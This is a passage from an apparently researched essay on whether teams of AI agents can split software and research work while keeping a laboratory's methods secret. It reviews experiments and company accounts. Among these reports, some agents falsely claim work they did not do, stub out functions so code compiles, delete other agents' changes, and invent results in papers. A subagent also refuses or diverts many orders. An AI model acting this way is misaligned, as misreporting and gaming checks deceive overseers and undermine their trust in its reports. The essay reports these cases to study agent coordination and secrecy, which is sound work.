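All the agents had the same tools. Kim and colleagues gave each team the same maximum total number of steps as the single agent, so each team member got fewer steps. The table shows average success rates for three of the five structures.

| Task | Single agent | Independent agents | Orchestrator and agents |
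|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Office tasks with many tools | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Fixing software issues | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |

Teams did far better on financial analysis because the work could run in parallel. A single agent searched one source after another and didn't cover enough material. In a team, one agent took news and regulation, another took company filings, and another assessed the effects on operations. Each could work without knowing much about the others' findings.

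The steps in each planning task had to happen in order. To craft a wall from diorite, a kind of stone, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. In the team version, an orchestrator assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. But looking up a recipe takes one step, and every agent could already see the inventory, so dividing the work only added messages.

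Missing information therefore doesn't explain the losses in planning. Messages between agents can't fully explain them either, because the independent agents sent none and did worst. Each had fewer steps, and nobody checked their results against one another. A laboratory could fix both problems without telling any agent more about the project.

### Equal budgets

Tran and Kiela (2026) controlled the budget more directly in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. They gave single agents and teams the same limit on thinking tokens, the text a model writes while reasoning. The questions required several facts in sequence, like the earlier one about the Sultan of Brunei's brother. The table averages the results over four models and two sets of questions.

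| Design | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 29% | 42% | 43% |
| Question divided into a sequence of steps | 36% | 38% | 39% |
| Question divided into parallel subtasks | 32% | 37% | 40% |
| Whole question to agents with different roles | 36% | 38% | 42% |
| Whole question to two debaters | 37% | 39% | 42% |
| Whole question to several agents, best answer chosen | 28% | 33% | 42% |

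A limit of 100 tokens is too low for useful reasoning. At 1,000 tokens, the single agent scored higher than every team. At 10,000, the teams whose members all received the whole question scored almost as well as the single agent, which suggests that small budgets had limited them. The teams that divided the question still scored about three to four points lower. Radhakrishnan and colleagues' model lost a similar amount, 3.8 points, when it answered sub-questions in separate contexts.

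Missing information doesn't explain all of that gap of a few points. On the harder set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 124 correctly as a single agent but not as a sequence of agents. In 23 of these, the right answer appeared in the team's reasoning but was lost before the final answer. The gap also varied widely between models. For the sequence at 10,000 tokens, it averaged about seven points for DeepSeek's model and two for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

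Tran and Kiela also argue that no team can beat an ideal single agent with the same information. A single agent with the full context could write any message a team member would write, then make the same decision the team makes from it. Its lowest possible error rate therefore can't be higher than the team's.

But real agents don't always use their context well. When Tran and Kiela replaced 30% of the context with random words, the single agent still did better, but at 70% the sequence of agents did. The argument also doesn't apply to teams that gather more information than the single agent does, as Kim and colleagues' teams did in financial analysis.

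### A rule for when teams help

Kim and colleagues propose that teams improve performance when a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time, and hurt it when the agent succeeds more often. If this is right, teams should help a laboratory with most hard research problems, since single agents presumably fail at them. The rule correctly predicted whether the best team would beat the single agent in 15 of 16 cases on software and command-line tasks. But the statistical term behind the rule is not significant when the analysis accounts for the study having only six kinds of task.

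Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the rule with six small and mid-sized models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. In each team, an orchestrator talked to the customer, a database agent looked up and changed records, and an advisor interpreted company policy. Yang and Shi enforced a generous token limit in every conversation, five to six times what a single agent typically wrote, whereas Kim and colleagues report matching token budgets only on average.

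The teams' success rate was still 28 percentage points lower on average than the single agents'. The rule predicted a gain in the two cases where a single agent's success rate was clearly below 45%, but the teams did worse there too, by 13 and 22 points. Many conversations ended because the team ran out of tokens. When Yang and Shi removed the token limit in those two cases, the teams at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times its typical number of tokens.

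One problem was that the orchestrator had never seen the definitions of the database agent's tools. Only 25% of its orders to change a record were carried out exactly as written. Another 13% named a tool that didn't exist, and 19% used the wrong names for a tool's inputs, though the system corrected these. The database agent refused or diverted 41%. In a trial on 15 tasks, giving the orchestrator the definitions raised the share of orders carried out as written from about 25% to 72%. Yang and Shi didn't repeat the full experiment with this change, so we don't know how much it would have improved the teams' success rate.

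The problem here is missing information, which would often be easy to supply. An airline, for example, has no reason to hide its tool definitions from its own orchestrator. If a laboratory's tool names gave away part of a secret method, it could rename them.

### Facts that only one agent has

Psychologists use a group test called a hidden profile to separate missing information from poor reasoning. All members receive some of the same facts, which favour a wrong answer. Each member also receives at least one fact that nobody else has, and only the pooled facts point to the right answer. The members don't know that their information differs.

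Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, gave such tasks to AI agents. In one, four agents choose between West City, across a bridge, East Town, through a tunnel, and North Hill, up a driveway or walking trails. All four know that West City has hotels with supplies, that East Town has shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide blocks the trails to North Hill. Each agent also has one fact of its own:

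- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire is blocking the truck.

The river and the dam mean that the bridge will soon be under water, and the truck and the fire suggest that the tunnel is impassable too. North Hill, by the driveway, is therefore the right choice, but an agent that knows only about the river has little reason to choose it.

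Li and colleagues tested 15 models on 65 tasks. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly 80.7% of the time, while groups whose members each had only some of the facts chose correctly 30.1% of the time, even after several rounds of discussion. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 67% in groups and 98% alone. This gap is probably much larger than on ordinary tasks, because Li and colleagues kept most of the tasks only if agents with partial information nearly always failed.

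Before discussion, the agents were right between 8% and 22% of the time, depending on the model. The errors at this stage came from missing information alone, because each agent had to decide from the facts it was given. Once discussion began, nothing prevented the agents from sharing their facts, so the remaining errors came mostly from poor communication. Li and colleagues confirmed this on 18 of the tasks by changing how the groups communicated.

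| How the group communicated | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 4% | 17% |
| An extra agent summarized each round | 24% | 71% |
| Structured exchange | 80% | 73% |
| Every agent revealed all its facts at the start | 93% | 98% |

In the structured exchange, each agent spent two rounds sharing one or two relevant facts and giving a reason why the leading option might be wrong, then summarized the strongest evidence before voting. Simply telling the agents to share everything was less effective, raising GPT-4.1's accuracy to only 47% on three of the tasks. Longer discussions didn't reliably help either, as accuracy on the same three tasks was 23% after 15 rounds of ordinary discussion and 13% after 20.

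People have the same difficulty. On those three tasks, human groups whose facts were divided among their members were right 39% of the time after discussion, compared with 60% for people who had all the facts from the start.

The most effective remedy is bad for secrecy because it puts every fact into every agent's transcript. A laboratory could instead have the agents report only to an orchestrator. Each agent would then see only the shared facts and its own, and the orchestrator would be in much the same position as the single agent that scored 80.7%.

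This works if the agents can report everything they know, which is easy when each has about eight facts. An agent that has spent a day on an experiment may have thousands of observations and must choose which to report. The news about the dam matters because the river is already high, but the agent that knows about the dam doesn't know about the river. The orchestrator would have to ask about the bridge, or tell the agents enough about the decision for them to recognize which facts matter.

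### Two agents building two features

Programming adds a difficulty, because the agents' work has to fit together. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks made from 12 open-source software libraries. Each task has two features that can coexist but often require changes to the same code. In a team, each agent saw only its own feature and worked on a separate copy of the code, but the agents could message each other at any time. A program then merged their changes and ran the tests for both features.

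Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that built both features. Each agent could take up to 100 actions, and raising that limit didn't help, so the pairs' lower success rate doesn't seem to come from a shortage of steps.

The agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages, yet they did no better than agents that couldn't communicate. Messages did help them avoid conflicting edits. When an agent's first message contained a plan, 29% of the merges had conflicts, compared with 52% otherwise. But in one case, two agents agreed on who would edit which lines and still failed, because they had never discussed which parameter values their code should use.

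Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts and classified the causes. In 42% of them, an agent had clearly explained what it was doing and its partner carried on as if that work didn't exist. In 32%, an agent broke a promise. One agent, for example, said it would add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had, but the check wasn't in the merged code. The remaining 26% were failures to communicate, such as leaving a direct question unanswered.

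Missing information was therefore a smaller problem than it first appears. Each agent started without its partner's instructions but could ask for them, and in the largest group of failures it had already received the information it needed. The broken promises are a partial exception, because the agents couldn't see each other's copies of the code and so couldn't check what their partners said.

Results with a newer model also suggest that much of the loss is avoidable. *Relic* (2026) describes a system for organizing groups of agents and reports a test on 47 of the CooperBench tasks with Claude Opus 4.6. The model still did worse in an ordinary pair, which completed 13 tasks compared with 26 for a single agent, but a pair organized by Relic completed 28. These results come from Relic's developers, and the difference between 26 and 28 could easily be chance. On the full benchmark, pairs using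 Relic completed 79% of the usable tasks.

Larger teams may be harder to coordinate. Khatua and colleagues found that success on 46 CooperBench tasks fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four. Some of this drop is to be expected if a feature was added for each extra agent, as the design of the main experiment suggests, because more code then has to pass its tests. But a laboratory that wants each agent to see very little would need far more than four agents.

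Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents should make their promises easier to check, for instance by pasting in a function's signature, which gives its name and inputs. The partner doesn't see how the function works, as with Parnas's modules, so this would suit a laboratory with a secret method as long as the signature doesn't reveal it.

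## Agents dividing large software projects

The pairs of agents in CooperBench each added one feature to an existing library. In 2026, several companies reported much larger projects, in which dozens or hundreds of agents wrote whole programs of up to a million lines. Many of these agents had very small assignments, which makes the projects look like evidence that research could be divided secretly.

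For secrecy, a narrow instruction is very different from narrow access. Suppose you ask a plumber to fix the kitchen tap and give him the keys to the whole house. His instruction is narrow, but he can still check the cellar if the fault turns out to be there. His success doesn't tell you how he would do if his access were also limited to the kitchen.

A narrow instruction offers some protection against a thief who copies an agent's transcript, since the transcript contains only what the agent read. An attacker who takes control of the running agent can still open every file, so the instruction offers almost no protection in that case.

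| Project | Instruction to each worker | Code it could read | Where division broke down |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler (Anthropic) | The whole goal, with the choice of what to do next | Everything | Every agent hit the same bug in the Linux kernel |
| Web browser (Cursor) | One task from a planner | Everything | In an early version, agents waited for each other and avoided hard tasks |
| SQLite rebuild (Cursor) | One task from a planner, plus a shared guide | Apparently everything | In an early version, planners built the same thing twice |
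| Bun rewrite (Anthropic) | One file or batch of errors, plus shared guides | Everything, including the original program | Agents disturbed each other's files, and parts of the code depended on each other in circles |

These are mostly companies' own accounts of products they sell. None compares workers who could read everything with workers who couldn't, and none matches budgets as the controlled experiments on agent teams do. They can show that a way of working is possible, but not how much worse the results would be if the workers could read less of the project.

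### A compiler and the Linux kernel

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into processor instructions. The agents produced 100,000 lines of code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, for just under $20,000. The compiler can compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

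There was no orchestrator. Every agent received the same description of the whole problem and its own copy of the repository (all the project's files). To claim a task, an agent wrote a small text file into a shared folder so that the others would choose different tasks. Agents began each new session with no memory of the project and spent considerable time working out its current state. Carlini therefore told them to keep extensive notes on the state of the work, and agents stuck on a bug often kept a list of failed approaches. If the compiler had been secret, these notes would have been the most valuable files for a thief to take.

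Dividing the work was easy while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could take a different one. Once 99% of the tests passed, each agent tried to compile a different small open-source program. The kernel came next, but compiling it was one giant task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents were no more useful than one.

Carlini made the task divisible again with GCC, an established compiler that handles the kernel correctly. His new test compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with the agents' compiler and the rest with GCC. If the resulting kernel worked, the agents' compiler had compiled the selected files correctly. If it didn't, the agent could compile some of them with GCC instead and test again. If one file out of 64 is causing the failure, halving the selection each time finds it in six tests. The agent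 then has its own bug to fix while the others work on different files.

This worked because GCC supplied a correct version of everything outside the agent's piece. A laboratory improving one part of an existing training method can do something similar by leaving the other parts unchanged. If the whole method is new, no finished version of the other parts exists. Even with GCC, some pairs of files failed together although each worked without the other, and Carlini needed another technique to search for such pairs.

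The agents also wrote functions that already existed elsewhere in the program, even though they could have searched the repository first. Carlini assigned one agent to merge the duplicates. Workers who couldn't search the repository would presumably write duplicates more often, and whoever merged them would have to read everyone's code.

Simon Willison reports on his weblog that Chris Lattner, a leading compiler engineer, reviewed the compiler the agents built and found it closer to a competent textbook implementation than to an experimental one. Claude had probably learned from its training how the parts of a compiler fit together, so every agent had a lot of context that nobody needed to write down. Agents working on a secret method wouldn't have that context from training.

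A smaller project also depended on shared notes. The developer kiankyars (2026) found that parallel agents helped only when their tasks had strict boundaries, but he came to regard the progress file and design notes they shared as part of the running system. These documents grew enormous, like the notes that used up the Relay players' ten minutes.

### Cursor's planners and workers

Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, had agents build a web browser from scratch. At first all the agents had equal status and coordinated through a shared file, which only one could edit at a time. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that 20 agents slowed to the output of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting. Cursor removed the waiting, but the agents chose small, safe changes and none took on the hard parts.

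Cursor then separated planners, which explore the code and create tasks, from workers, which carry them out. Hundreds of workers ran at once for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code. *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin's later account of the system, describes workers who are "unaware of the larger system" and never communicate with each other. When a worker finishes, it sends the planner that requested the task one report covering what it did, its concerns, its findings and any departures from the plan. A planner can pass part of its area to a subplanner, which can divide its own part the same way.

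This sounds very close to what a laboratory with a secret would want, except that each worker had its own copy of the whole repository and could look up anything its instruction left out. Workers also sometimes went beyond their assignments. When Cursor required the program to be free of errors before every change, one small mistake could halt the whole system, as workers left their own tasks and all tried to fix it. Cursor got more done by tolerating a small, steady number of errors and expecting other agents to fix them.

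Even with full access to the code, the agents lacked information that was only in people's heads, which a planner therefore couldn't pass on. Told to implement the published web standards, they worked extensively on features that hardly anyone uses. Nobody had said that pages should load reasonably fast, so Cursor had to add explicit time limits. In an early version of the browser, the agents also settled on a design that could never have grown into a full browser, which Lin blames on the original specification.

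When Cursor announced the browser, its continuous integration tests were failing and it had no build instructions. After Cursor added some, Willison built a working copy that showed Google's home page mostly correctly, but with badly styled buttons and a garbled tab name.

Cursor later rebuilt its system and tested the old and new versions on another task, in which each had to write a replacement for the database SQLite from its 835-page manual. In the old version, two planners with no information about each other could build the same component in different places and in incompatible ways, which Cursor calls "split-brain design". According to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, agents in the new version recorded their decisions in shared design documents, and code that relied on a decision had to link to the document. The agents also maintained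 a short guide to surprising findings that every agent received.

With the model Grok 4.5, the old system accumulated over 70,000 conflicting edits in two hours and produced three separate packages for handling SQL, the database's query language. The new system stayed below 1,000 conflicts, and all its runs eventually passed every test. This is the closest to a controlled comparison in these accounts, and it favours sharing more context. But Cursor also changed how the system stored and merged code, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the shared documents.

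The SQLite runs also suggest that workers can be less capable than planners. The job cost $5,153 with Claude Opus 4.8 in both roles and $1,339 with Opus as the planner and a much cheaper model as the worker. Both versions passed all the tests. According to Cursor, this works because the planner settles the ambiguous questions and the workers only have to follow its decisions. In a secret project, those decisions could be what the laboratory wants to hide, and at least some of them would reach the workers as instructions.

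Cursor did withhold SQLite's source code, its tests and internet access, so that the agents couldn't copy the answer. This kept the agents from using information from outside the project, whereas a laboratory with a secret needs to keep its workers from seeing the rest of the project.

### Rewriting Bun one file at a time

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how up to 64 Claude agents translated Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. The Zig version had about 535,000 lines. Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which bought it. He used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, and the agents' computing would have cost about $165,000 at public prices.

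In the first phase, for each of the 1,448 files, one agent translated the file, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth applied the corrections. Assignments this small were possible because the original program already determined how the files fit together. Sumner also spent about three hours with Claude writing a guide to translating Zig's patterns into Rust's, and had agents go through the whole program to make a table of how long each piece of data must stay in memory. The translators followed both documents, so agents working separately made the same choices.

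A translator probably needed little more than its own file, the two documents and the signatures of the functions its file used. Sumner had no reason to try giving it only those, but doing so would have provided evidence about narrow access. Even then, every transcript would still have contained the guide, just as the Towers of Hanoi prompts contained the strategy.

The first attempt failed within minutes because the agents shared working copies of the files. One agent temporarily set aside all uncommitted changes, including other agents' work, and another discarded changes. Sumner banned the commands responsible and spread the agents over four copies. These collisions had nothing to do with missing context. Giving each agent its own copy would have prevented them, but the machine didn't have enough disk space.

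Circular dependencies were harder. The old program was a single unit, and Sumner wanted to split it into about 100 smaller ones that could be compiled separately. This fails if two units depend on each other, for example if the networking code and the file-handling code each need the other. No one working on only one of those units can decide which should change. Sumner had agents classify the interdependent code across the program and write down where each part should go, and other agents then moved it. That left about 16,000 compiler errors, which a program sorted by unit and file so that 64 agents could fix them in parallel.

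Agents also followed narrow instructions too literally. When told to get all the units to compile, some did so by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones. Another agent left a temporary value of 64 in place of a larger one, with a note that a later phase would fill in the right number, but none did. The mistake cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the lower limit. It was one of 19 known faults that the rewrite introduced, despite a test suite that makes over a million checks.

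The reviewers come closest to narrow access. Sumner says that each one saw only the changed lines and none of the translator's reasoning. One reviewer noticed that the new code would free memory while another component was still using it. Someone who knows that component can see this from a few lines. But at least some reviewers must have had much more than the changed lines, because in the trial run they compared each translation with the original file and the two guides, and Sumner later checked that reviewers were catching differences between the old code and the new.

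### Cognition's case for sharing everything

Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, had argued against such systems before any of these projects. Yan (2025), in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, recommends giving every agent the full trace of what the others have done. According to jxnl.co's (2025) explanation of Cognition's position, a full trace includes the files an agent examined, the questions it asked and the answers it received.

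Yan imagines two agents building a copy of the game Flappy Bird, one making the background and the other the bird. The first misunderstands and produces scenery from Super Mario, while the second makes a bird that moves wrongly. Giving both agents the original request may prevent these mistakes, but the bird and background can still clash visually because each agent chose a style without seeing the other's work. Yan writes, "Actions carry implicit decisions." He advises builders to rule out by default any design in which agents can't see those decisions, and suggests using a single agent that works through the task in order.

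This would put the whole project into every transcript, as when agents in a group revealed all their facts. In Yan's example, a sentence about the visual style would be enough, just as "at 20 degrees" was for salt and sugar. But the planner has to think of that sentence, and a large project involves thousands of choices that nobody would think to mention. The example shows how division can fail, but because it is invented, it isn't evidence of how often this happens.

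By April 2026 Cognition had partly changed its mind. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, reports that teams work when one agent does all the writing and the others advise it. Cognition's reviewing agent finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes that Devin submits, about 58% of them severe. The reviewer works best when it starts without Devin's context. Yan thinks this is partly because models reason better over shorter texts, and partly because a reviewer that hasn't read the user's instructions can question bad ones.

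The reviewer starts without Devin's context but has wide access and rediscovers whatever context it needs by reading the code, so this only looks like a case in which less context is better. Devin then uses its information about the user's wishes to decide which reported bugs matter. Yan gives no figures for reviewers that shared Devin's context. The Decoder reports that when Cursor tried reviewers with the worker's full transcript, with only its output and with only the codebase, none of them caught everything and a combination was more reliable.

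Other kinds of help required agents to share more context. When a cheaper model consulted a stronger one, Cognition got reasonable results by passing on the cheaper model's entire context, because a selection might leave out something the stronger model needed. Cognition also has manager agents that divide a large task among other copies of Devin. The managers gave overly detailed instructions about code they didn't know well, and assumed that the other agents could see information that only the manager had. By default, the agents didn't share their discoveries with one another.

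Yan also points out that the browser and compiler projects had simple tests of success, which most real software lacks.

### What context is worth to skilled people

None of these accounts measures how much context helps. Kwa and colleagues (2025) measured this for people in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. When outside contractors worked on the same issues as the maintainers who look after a software repository's code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long.

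This gap probably reflects the contractors' lack of a maintainer's experience with the project more than narrow access, since they needed the code to fix the issues. Each new compiler agent also started without that experience. Agents read much faster than people, so the gap may be smaller for them. The maintainers may also have been better at this kind of work, which would make context look more valuable than it is.

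Kwa and colleagues note that new employees start being useful after about a month, and suggest that an AI system capable of a month's work could acquire context in the same way. Such a system would learn much of the recipe as it worked. But a maintainer's advantage also includes knowing how to run the tests, where to find a function and which parts of the code break easily. A laboratory could put much of this into every worker's instructions, like the Mosaic groups' conventions, but the comparison doesn't show how much that would reduce the 5- to 18-fold difference.

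## Agents dividing research

Teams of agents have also searched the scientific literature, trained models and proved theorems. In almost all of the systems below, a person sets the overall question and agents divide the work. For two of the systems, researchers removed the agents' access to earlier findings and measured the effect. Those experiments come closer to a test of secret research than anything in the software projects.

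### Searching the literature

Literature search should be easy to divide, because the information already exists. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product in which a lead agent plans how to answer a user's question and several subagents search at the same time. The subagents report to the lead agent and can't coordinate with each other. One test question asked for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The agents working together found them, while a single agent searched too slowly.

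Anthropic's lead agent at first gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then researched the 2021 car chip shortage, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic concluded that each subagent needs an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. Much of this defines the scope of the task, with little explanation of its purpose. For example, the instruction "Cover only 2021" would have prevented some of the confusion without explaining why the research was needed.

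On Anthropic's internal test, a team of agents did 90% better than a single agent. But teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents used about four times as many. On a separate test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance, so the 90% gain is weak evidence for the value of separate contexts. Anthropic also found teams a poor fit for work in which every agent needs the same context or the pieces depend heavily on each other. Experimental research often has both features.

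### Agents that can't read earlier findings

Schmidgall and Moor (2025), in *AgentRxiv*, gave agents a library of the agents' own papers. The human researchers set the goal of raising a small model's accuracy on 500 mathematics problems by changing how it was prompted. A "laboratory" was a team of agents that read papers, planned and ran an experiment, and wrote up the result. The laboratory completed 40 of these projects, reading five of its earlier papers and five public ones before each. In a comparison run, it could read public papers but none of its own.

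Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had five agents work in parallel on training small models out of bad behaviours such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). People chose the behaviours and the tests. Each agent received a briefing on the behaviour, the names of the tests and the rules, along with a survey of published methods that other agents had compiled. It began a fresh session for each new method, with a memory file of what it had already tried. The agents posted their results and code to a shared forum, and a leaderboard ranked every method.

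The table shows what happened without some of this information. Schmidgall and Moor's scores are the share of problems the model solved with the best prompting method found. Chen and colleagues' scores are for sycophancy, and show how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the best method closed, as a share of that gap.

| Information | Study | With it | Without it |
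|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory's own earlier papers | Schmidgall and Moor | 78.2% | 73.4% to 73.8% |
| Other laboratories' papers (averages) | Schmidgall and Moor | 78.7% | 77.4% |
| Other agents' results | Chen and colleagues | 23.3% | 17.1% |
| Survey of published methods | Chen and colleagues | 29.4% | 20.7% |

When Schmidgall and Moor's laboratory of agents couldn't read its own earlier papers, it hardly improved after about ten projects and ended up solving at least 22 fewer problems than when it could. Access to other laboratories' papers added only about one percentage point to accuracy, but it sped up progress. Three laboratories that shared papers reached 76.2% after seven papers, while a single laboratory needed 23. If, as seems likely, each of the three wrote seven, they wrote about 21 in total, so sharing saved time but little work. They also sometimes duplicated each other's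 experiments.

These results suggest that a laboratory could isolate several lines of research from each other with only modest losses, as long as each line has its own records. A thief who broke into one line would then not get the others. But after 40 projects, a line's full records contain the complete recipe for its own best method.

Isolation seems to have done more harm in Chen and colleagues' experiment, where agents kept their own memory files but still made about a quarter less progress without the forum. However, Chen and colleagues ran each condition only once and call the result only suggestive. The complete system scored 23.3% in one comparison and 29.4% in the other. Unless the two comparisons were set up differently, chance alone can produce a gap as large as the forum's apparent effect.

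### Browsing other agents' findings

Wen, Qiu and colleagues compared ways of sharing among nine agents in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (summarized in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, 2026). Each agent worked in its own isolated workspace and tried to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. People chose the problem and the score, which runs from 0 (no better than the weak model) to 1 (as good as training on correct labels). Two of the researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days, and the agents reached 0.97 in five days. When the researchers tried one of the agents' best methods at production scale, it brought no clear improvement, so the score probably overstates how useful the methods are.

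While developing the system, Wen and colleagues found that putting a full copy of all the findings in every agent's workspace worked better than giving agents a keyword search or a more flexible search tool. Agents mostly typed keywords even into the flexible tool, so they missed useful findings they didn't know to search for. Browsing a full copy let them come across such findings.

Wen and colleagues give no figures for this comparison, but it fits the earlier example of the colleague in a meeting who happens to have tried an idea last week. Giving each agent a full copy is also the least secret of the three arrangements, because an attacker who controls one agent has the findings of all nine. A search tool could at least record what each agent asks for and refuse unusual requests.

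### Deciding in advance what to try

An orchestrator could hide the reasoning behind a project by giving each agent a specific idea to test. Wen and colleagues tried something similar by having Claude write a large pool of specific ideas beforehand, and the results were much worse. Many of the ideas were variations on one approach, and many that sounded good did not work. A fixed workflow also hurt results because it led agents to run full experiments when a quick test could have shown that an idea was hopeless.

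Agents that were each given a different but vague direction improved faster and finished higher than agents without assigned directions, which soon converged on a few approaches. But an agent with a vague direction has to work out the method itself, so its transcript will contain the method and the reasons for it.

The benefit of assigned directions may depend on the problem. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from a human researcher's idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own, and found similar results. They also gave five agents five different human ideas. The agents' methods were more varied at first, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods.

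Chen and colleagues also ran versions in which the agents could change only one part of the training. This resembles Byrnes's example of the engineer who can see only the laser. On sycophancy, agents that could write any training data but had to use a standard training method closed 4.5% of the gap, while unrestricted agents closed 26.4%. Allowing the restricted agents one extra technique, which compares the model with a frozen copy of itself during training, raised their result to 18.7%. Much of the possible improvement was in the training method, so agents working only on data couldn't reach it.

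The rule limited what these agents could do, whereas secrecy would limit what they could see. Each result again comes from a single run. Working on data alone was much more successful in another trial, where Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. This closed 65% of the safety gap, while Anthropic's full training of the released model closed 72%. A project can therefore sometimes be divided by component, but the person dividing it may not know beforehand which component will produce the improvement.

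### Scoring and checking experiments

Scoring needs very little context. In Chen and colleagues' system, a separate program loaded each trained model, ran the tests and returned the scores. It needed no explanation of how the agent had trained the model. The operating system blocked the agents from seeing the final test, which checked whether their methods worked more generally, so they couldn't tailor a method to it.

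Checking whether an agent had followed the rules took much more information. Before training, the agent had to write a short paper giving its objective, data and settings. Another agent compared the paper with the code and rejected it if it left out any detail needed to reproduce the run. Such a paper would be useful to anyone supervising the research, but also to anyone trying to steal it, because its few pages had been checked for the details needed to reproduce the run.

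In AgentRxiv, separating planning from implementation let flaws in a plan reach the finished paper. Some plans relied on a setting that makes a model's answers more varied, which certain models didn't accept. When the code produced an error, the agent deleted the setting and carried on, although the method made no sense without it. The system had no way to revise the plan, so the paper described the method as if it had worked. An agent that doesn't know what a setting is for would presumably make this mistake more often, but Schmidgall and Moor didn't test that. They also found papers with results that the experiments had never produced, and people had to check the code and output before the team reported any score.

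### Good engineering and poor research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents a central question from each of two unpublished papers, but not the papers. For each question, an orchestrator running Claude Opus 4.8 could delegate work to subagents. It had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional money for computing. The papers' authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

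The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing rented machines that were failing. But the researchers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Restricted context can't explain the rejections, because the orchestrators had access to everything in their projects.

One question was how to detect when the data a model receives in use differs from its training data. The agent ruled out six approaches within 14 hours, mostly with small artificial tests, and then wrote a paper arguing that no such method could work. It still had more than 100 hours left. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called it "a huge leap" to draw this conclusion from a few failed attempts.

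A reviewing subagent that saw only the finished paper and a review form still found serious faults, and raised many of the same objections as the authors. It never recommended acceptance, but since both papers were bad, we don't know whether it would have recognized a good one. The orchestrators had a wider view of the work, but they responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of fixing the faults. They could have made a fresh start with new subagents that knew nothing of the failed approaches, but they rarely did.

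The orchestrator's wide access helped it check the subagents' work. Subagents gave false or invented results five times, and the orchestrator caught all five because it had been instructed to double-check their work. It would probably have missed some of them if it had seen only the subagents' summaries.

A software fault also wiped the agents' working context, 14 times in one run and five in the other. Each time, the system restarted the agent and pointed it back to its project files. Kirgis and colleagues don't think this affected the outcome, since the run with fewer interruptions failed in much the same way. But there were only two runs and both went poorly, so the comparison is weak evidence that agents can do without the lost context.

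Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same problems. The graders may have been harsher because they knew that AI had written the papers and because they had answered the questions in their own way. The team also acknowledges that several of its core members are publicly sceptical that AI will soon automate its own development. They plan to test newer models on more papers.

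### Combining the findings

Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) measured how reliable Kosmos, a research system, is at different kinds of work. A scientist gives Kosmos an objective and a dataset. In each cycle, it assigns up to ten specific tasks to agents, each of which either analyses data or searches publications. Summaries of their results go into a shared record, which Kosmos uses to write the next tasks. A run involves about 200 tasks.

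Independent scientists checked 102 statements from three of its reports. They confirmed 85.5% of the statements based on data analysis and 82.1% of those based on publications, but only 57.9% of those that combined or interpreted findings. The percentages imply that this last group was small, with 11 of 19 statements confirmed.

In one study, Kosmos concluded from the chemicals in cooled mouse brains that cells were recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, and tried to rule out that they were making new ones. Mitchener and colleagues point out that the data couldn't settle this because it recorded the amount of each chemical, not how fast the cells were producing it. An agent can calculate every correlation correctly without noticing that limitation.

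The system made the interpretive mistakes even though it had the shared record when it wrote its reports. More context therefore isn't always enough, although the record was made of summaries and may have lost details that mattered. *Beyond AI as Assistants* (2026) describes CosmoEvolve, a similar arrangement for cosmology in which the lead agent sees a summary of the laboratory's state and assigns tasks to "student" agents that work independently. Each agent can use only the tools on its own approved list, and a laboratory with a secret could use such lists to limit access.

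People with full access to the logs also draw wrong conclusions. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* reports on three automated research projects at Arcadia Impact, each of which produced a couple of hundred sets of code changes full of jargon. Researchers who read them often formed a biased or incorrect impression. Agreement among copies of one model is a weak safeguard because, as Bowkis and colleagues warn, the copies may make similar mistakes.

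### Dividing a mathematical proof

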